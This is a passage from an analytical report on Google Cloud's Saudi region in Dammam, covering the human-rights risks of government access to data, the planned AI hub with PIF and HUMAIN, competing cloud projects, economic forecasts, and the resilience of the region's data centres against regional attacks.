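This is the way of getting the name that is most likely to leave a public trace. The joint statement acknowledges that Google reports the government requests it receives through formal channels. But a national total in Google's Transparency Report doesn't show whether the data was in Dammam, and a quiet threat to a local manager might never be counted. Google also hasn't said publicly which Saudi requests it would refuse.

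The region probably makes the most difference for foreign companies. The Danish developer with Saudi users has no office in the Kingdom, so the police could do little to it while its data was in Europe. If it moves the data to Dammam, the data will be on machines under Saudi jurisdiction, and Google will normally have the encryption keys.

### A demand to the customer

The police would probably find it easier to ask the app company. It can open its own database, so no encryption arrangement with Google or CNTXT would prevent access. Its managers live in Riyadh and would take a risk by refusing. If the customer were a ministry, the state would already have the data.

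Google probably wouldn't notice, because a company reading its own records looks the same whatever the purpose. The request wouldn't appear in the Transparency Report either, because it never reached Google. The person who wrote the post might not learn of the request until they were arrested.

Alphabet cites the Trusted Cloud Principles, a set of industry commitments, as part of its response to human rights concerns. Under those principles, governments should ask the customer for data before they ask the cloud provider. In most countries this protects customers, because they can then contest the demand in court, but in Saudi Arabia it directs the police to the company least able to refuse.

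For Saudi companies, though, the region adds little to a risk that their users already faced. The police could make the same demand if the Riyadh company kept its database in Frankfurt.

### Pressure on the key holders

If the app company has bought CNTXT's key service, officials could press CNTXT or SITE to approve a request that the customer's policy would refuse. They would also need the encrypted files, which Google stores, so either Google would have to comply with a demand or someone with a login to the company's account would have to help. CNTXT arranges customer support, and its staff may have logins to some accounts, but the contracts that would show whether they do are private.

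The key holders would find a Saudi order very hard to refuse, so the keys that help against an American order may protect against a Saudi one no better than Google's ordinary encryption does.

Officials could also tell the key holders to withhold a key, which would lock a company out of its own data. The Saudi government has detained businessmen to obtain their assets, so it might find this useful, even though withholding a key would reveal nothing about dissidents.

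The organisations under pressure would hold any record of these key requests, and Google's Transparency Report covers only government requests to Google.

### An insider

The police might instead recruit someone with access, as the Saudi state did at Twitter. SumOfUs argued that Dammam would make this easier because Aramco would build the site and hire most of its staff. This account of Aramco's role conflicts with the 2020 agreement, under which Google establishes and operates the region.

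The concern about local staff is still reasonable. The rule on Saudi cybersecurity staff and CNTXT's local support help keep foreigners away from a ministry's files, but they also mean that more of the people near a dissident's data have homes and families within the government's reach. Google has not publicly answered Human Rights Watch's question about how it would vet such employees.

Technical controls help more here than against a demand to the customer. If the customer has bought external keys or uses Google's access records and approvals, a Google engineer who searched for one user's name would risk discovery. The controls help much less against an employee of the app company who uses an ordinary login.

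An insider's spying might be discovered late or never made public. The two Twitter employees spied in 2014 and 2015, about four years before prosecutors charged them. Transparency reports count government requests, so they would not include data taken by an insider.

### Whether Google is a special case

Access Now has raised the same objections against Google's competitors. In 2021 it named Microsoft and Amazon alongside Google, and in May 2024 it called on Amazon to halt its own Saudi region (Access Now, 2024). It described Amazon's answer to its questions as "brief, inadequate, and dismissive".

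Most of the risk therefore applies to any cloud region in Saudi Arabia, since the police can pressure a Saudi customer or recruit an insider whatever the provider. Aramco's role is more specific to Google. The joint statement called the partnership with a state-owned company an additional concern even before CNTXT became the exclusive seller to Saudi customers and held some of their keys.

### Disclosures that could settle the dispute

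No public evidence shows that the Saudi authorities have obtained or misused data from the Dammam region in its three years of operation. This is mildly reassuring, but outsiders would not normally be able to detect a demand for data made to a customer or a key holder.

Google could settle much of the argument by publishing a summary of its assessment, with the assessor's name and the steps it took. It could also report how many Saudi requests concerned data in Dammam and how many it refused. CNTXT and SITE could publish how many key requests gave a legal demand as the reason, how many of those they approved, and whether anyone can override a customer's policy. An outside auditor with access to the logs could check these figures and examine how Google and CNTXT vet their staff.

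Even then, demands made directly to customers would stay hidden, because only the customers could report them, and Saudi companies would have good reason to keep quiet.

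## The region's place in Saudi AI computing

Google's Dammam region has been open since 2023. The AI hub is a planned expansion of that region. Google and PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, announced the hub in 2024 and do not appear to have opened it. Some reports wrongly described Google's Saudi region as still unopened in 2026. They may have confused it with the hub, or with the Saudi regions that Microsoft and Amazon planned to open at the end of that year.

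### What Google and PIF have announced

Google Cloud and PIF signed their agreement on 30 October 2024 at an investment conference in Riyadh (Google Cloud, 2024). The hub would be near Dammam and would contain both tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs, and graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI chip Nvidia is best known for. Customers would use them through Vertex AI. Google and PIF also planned joint research to improve the Arabic of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The agreement depended on regulatory approvals, and the announcement gave no price, capacity or opening date.

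On 13 May 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced that it and PIF would invest $10 billion in the hub. They didn't disclose how they would split the cost or how many years the spending would cover. Google promised that the hub would offer Gemini, the image generator Imagen and the video generator Veo. It no longer mentioned regulatory approvals, but it didn't say that it had received them.

The 2025 announcement also included HUMAIN, the AI company that PIF had launched that month. Google said only that the hub would "be launched with" HUMAIN, which could mean that HUMAIN is a co-owner, an operator, a large customer or little more than a local sponsor.

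Neither announcement mentions CNTXT, but under Google's current terms Saudi companies would have to buy the hub's services from CNTXT. Google could agree to different terms with HUMAIN, and would have a reason to if HUMAIN became the hub's main user.

### What is running, and what has a licence

Some Google AI services, including the main parts of Vertex AI, already run in Dammam without the hub. But the Gemini models offered to Saudi customers may not all run on machines in the Kingdom, because a cloud provider can accept a request in one country and compute the answer in another. A customer with a data residency obligation therefore has to check each model separately.

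The hub needs American permission as well as Saudi money. In October 2023 the United States began to require a licence for exports of the most powerful AI chips to Saudi Arabia, including chips for data centres run by American companies. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed HUMAIN to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Saudi Compute, an anonymous website that tracks Saudi projects, gives the same figure for approved chips.

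That licence was for HUMAIN, so it doesn't show that Google is allowed to fill the hub with chips. Google doesn't appear to have announced a licence for the hub, a delivery of TPUs or the start of construction. It may have made progress without announcing it, since cloud companies often reveal little about a site before it opens. But the public evidence shows only a funded plan.

### How large the Saudi projects are

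Google hasn't given the hub's capacity in megawatts, the usual measure of a data centre's size, and there is no reliable public figure for the existing region. Saudi Arabia as a whole had about 440 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, up from 68 in 2021 (Diaaeddine, 2026, *Saudi Arabia’s data center race*). More than 60 data centres share that total, so Google's part must be well below it.

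HUMAIN aims to have 3 gigawatts by 2030, nearly seven times what the whole country had in 2025. If it started from almost nothing at the end of that year, it would have to add about 600 megawatts a year, while the whole Saudi industry added an average of 93 megawatts a year between 2021 and 2025. The chips that Washington approved in November 2025 would use perhaps 70 megawatts, assuming about 2 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. HUMAIN will therefore need many more licences.

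Microsoft and Amazon are arriving about three years after Google. In August, Microsoft (2026) promised to open its region in the Eastern Province, which includes Dammam, in November 2026. Microsoft's list of regions still marked it "coming soon" on 28 November, according to آيفينيكس's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), a status page by a software agency that builds applications for Saudi clients. The agency cautions that such lists often change only on opening day. Amazon said at the end of August that its region was on track for December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026).

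| Project | Announced size or investment | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Dammam region | Not disclosed | Open since 2023 |
| Google and PIF's AI hub | $10 billion, shared | Planned, no public opening date |
| HUMAIN's data centres | 3 gigawatts by 2030 | In development |
| Amazon's Saudi region | More than $5.3 billion | Due in December 2026 |
| Amazon's AI capacity with HUMAIN | Up to 50 megawatts by 2028 | Planned |
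| Microsoft's Saudi Arabia East | $2.1 billion, according to Saudi Compute | Due in November 2026, still "coming soon" on the 28th |
| Oracle's regions in Jeddah and Riyadh | Not disclosed | Both open, Jeddah since 2020 |

The investment figures are only roughly comparable. The companies don't say how much they would spend on buildings and how much on chips, which wear out or become obsolete much sooner.

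### Aramco's half of HUMAIN

Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of HUMAIN on 1 November 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). The purchase followed a non-binding plan from October 2025, and PIF kept the other 51%. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 and contributing AI, computing and digital assets, according to the joint statement reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). Aramco and PIF haven't put a public price on those assets, so the $5.3 billion obtained by dividing the cash by the stake is not a valuation of HUMAIN.

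They haven't listed the assets either. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* names two that Aramco held when it signed the plan: its subsidiary Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 chips from Groq, an American company whose chips run trained AI models. The joint statement doesn't mention CNTXT, so Aramco may have kept its 51% stake in the reseller.

The purchase ties the two state investors, Aramco and PIF, more closely to Google's Saudi business. Aramco holds most of CNTXT and almost half of HUMAIN. PIF is Google's co-investor in the hub, and it owns most of HUMAIN as well as SITE, which helps run CNTXT's key service. A dispute between Google and HUMAIN over the hub would therefore also be a dispute with Aramco and PIF.

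### Google as the centre of the plan, or one supplier among several

There is a good case that Google is central to Saudi AI computing. PIF has agreed to invest in Google's hub instead of just buying computing as a customer. The $10 billion investment is nearly twice the minimum Amazon announced for its Saudi region. Google also opened its region three years before its two largest rivals expected to open theirs, and it has the registration needed for the most secret government data. Leaving would be costly for ministries that moved to Dammam in those years, because they would have to rewrite software built around Google's databases.

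HUMAIN also has deals with several of Google's competitors. Microsoft says it is working with HUMAIN on AI products for the Saudi market. Amazon's share of HUMAIN's planned AI capacity would include its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's. In an interview with Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the chipmaker Qualcomm said HUMAIN was the first customer for its data-centre products. Saudi Compute also lists a 500-megawatt site with xAI and a joint venture with AMD and Cisco that aims for 1 gigawatt by 2030.

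HUMAIN also competes with Google. It develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model, while PIF and Google are supposed to be improving Gemini's Arabic. PIF therefore has money in both efforts and doesn't need Gemini to outcompete ALLaM. When PIF and Aramco described HUMAIN's future in November 2026, eighteen months after the hub announcement, they didn't mention Google.

The second view fits the evidence on AI computing better. HUMAIN is spreading its orders across several American chip designers, which is sensible for a company that depends on foreign export licences and wants low prices. The first view is stronger for ordinary cloud services, where Google has a working region and a long head start over Amazon and Microsoft, though Oracle entered the Kingdom before it. Google's position in AI would change if the hub opened at a size in line with its budget.

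### Three forecasts that don't add up to one

Google commissioned three economic forecasts from Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy. Together they come to $215 billion, but that sum has no meaning.

| Forecast | Project | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $109 billion | The Dammam region | Gross output in Saudi Arabia | 2024 to 2030 |
| $71 billion | The AI hub | Saudi GDP | Eight years |
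| $35 billion | The AI hub | "Economic benefit" to the United States | By 2040 |

Gross output counts every sale, including sales between businesses, while GDP counts only the value added at each step. If a Saudi software firm buys 40 riyals' worth of computing to make a product it sells for 100 riyals, gross output rises by 140 riyals. GDP rises by at most 100, because the product's price already includes the computing. The $109 billion would therefore be smaller if Access Partnership had measured it the same way as the $71 billion.

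The two Saudi forecasts probably also overlap, because the hub is an expansion of the region and both figures depend on Saudi businesses using more of Google's services in some of the same years. For example, a hospital that began using Google's AI tools in 2028 could count toward both.

The $35 billion figure is for the United States and covers a longer period. Google attributes it to new business from the use of cloud and AI, and to the American staff and resources that would build and run the hub. In the same announcement, Google forecast $20 billion in AI-related revenue for American companies, which may be partly or wholly included in the $35 billion. Some of that revenue would presumably come from Saudi customers and so could be a cost to the Kingdom.

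The research firm IDC, which Microsoft paid, expects Microsoft, its partners and its cloud customers to generate $44 billion in new revenue for the Saudi economy from 2027 to 2030. It attributes only 13.4% of that to Microsoft's new region, which is about $5.9 billion, or roughly $1.5 billion a year. Access Partnership's estimate for Google's region is nearly $16 billion a year. Revenue and gross output aren't identical, but a tenfold gap between two similar projects is more likely to come from the method than from the data centres. IDC separated the region's contribution from the rest of Microsoft's business, while Access Partnership may have credited Google's region with much of what customers would have done with cloud services anyway.

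Google called the $71 billion figure preliminary and said the hub "could" add that much. All three forecasts are best read as estimates of what might happen if Saudi companies adopt the technology quickly. They aren't evidence of what the region has earned since it opened.

### Building data centres within reach of Iran

In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard later named Google among 18 companies it considered targets. Dammam is on the same coast, about 50 kilometres from Bahrain's capital.

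The damaged sites were Amazon's, and Google's region was in service in late November, according to آيفينيكس. Lasting damage in Dammam is therefore unlikely, though a short disruption in the spring is still possible. The Revolutionary Guard threatened companies, which put Google's Gulf sites at risk but doesn't show that Iran had singled out Dammam.

Companies have continued to invest since then. The strongest evidence is Amazon, which had suffered the damage but five months later confirmed the December opening of its Saudi region and expanded its agreement with HUMAIN. Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion by 2030 on the Gulf's digital resilience (Warner, 2026, *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*). HUMAIN and Infra, the Saudi infrastructure fund, signed financing deals worth $667 million in November (Arab News, 2026, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand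 Saudi AI infrastructure*). The strikes also did not change the reasons for building in the Gulf. The region still has energy and state capital, and Saudi law still keeps government data in the country.

The argument for lasting risk is that these commitments show what investors will tolerate but do not make a data centre any harder to hit. It is a large building at a fixed address, full of expensive equipment that depends on outside power and cooling. A cheap drone can stop it working without destroying it. Companies had also committed money to several of these projects before the strikes, and they may finish a half-built site even if they would no longer choose the location. Later phases, which make up most of HUMAIN's 2030 target, are easier to cancel.

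Both arguments can be right because they apply to different parties. An investor with sites on several continents can accept the occasional loss of one and charge customers for the risk, but a Saudi ministry with all its files in Dammam can't spread the risk that way. The type of AI work also matters. A company training a model can save its progress and restart elsewhere, while a hospital that relies on an AI service needs it to stay available.

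### Data that can't leave and has nowhere to go

Running software in two of Dammam's zones protects a customer if one zone fails, but an attack or a long power failure could affect several neighbouring zones at once. Customers usually protect against that by keeping a copy in another region and switching to it when the first region fails (failover).

Google has only one region in Saudi Arabia. Government data can't leave the Kingdom without specific legal permission, so a ministry can't fail over to Google's data centres in Frankfurt, or to the much closer ones in Doha. Encrypting a backup first probably wouldn't help, since the rule covers data in any form. The rule is meant to protect the state's files from foreign governments, but keeping them in one region leaves them more exposed to a foreign attack.

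The conflict is milder for other customers. A bank can keep a copy abroad if the Saudi Central Bank approves, though it would need to apply well before an emergency. The retailer in Jeddah can copy its data to any country that satisfies the transfer rules. But a private company that chooses one of the stricter data-boundary packages accepts a similar limit, because it can then create new resources only in Dammam.

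A ministry's best option is a second provider inside the Kingdom. Oracle markets its Jeddah and Riyadh regions for this purpose, and both are far from Dammam. Microsoft would be a weaker choice because its region list places its Saudi region in Dammam and shows no paired region. The provider would also need a CST registration that covers the ministry's data.

Copying files to Oracle is fairly simple, but running the ministry's services there is much harder. Software written for Google's databases may need rewriting, and staff would have to maintain and test two versions. Many customers would settle for a stored backup. After an attack, they would still have their records but might need days or weeks to restore services, and they would lose any changes made since the last copy.

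The encryption keys need a backup as well. If the ministry copies files still encrypted with CNTXT's external keys, it can't read them in Riyadh unless the key manager still works. If it decrypts the files first, the second provider has to protect them with its own controls. Before relying on either method, the ministry should find out where CNTXT and SITE keep the key manager and its backup.

Google could remove much of the problem by opening a second Saudi region far from the Gulf coast. The AI hub won't do that if Google builds it near Dammam, as announced. The government could instead allow encrypted copies to be stored abroad in a data embassy under Saudi law. Estonia put its data embassy in Luxembourg so the state could keep running if it lost its data centres at home. The draft Global AI Hub Law is mainly about bringing foreign data into Saudi Arabia, so Saudi ministries would probably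 need a separate exception to send their own data out.
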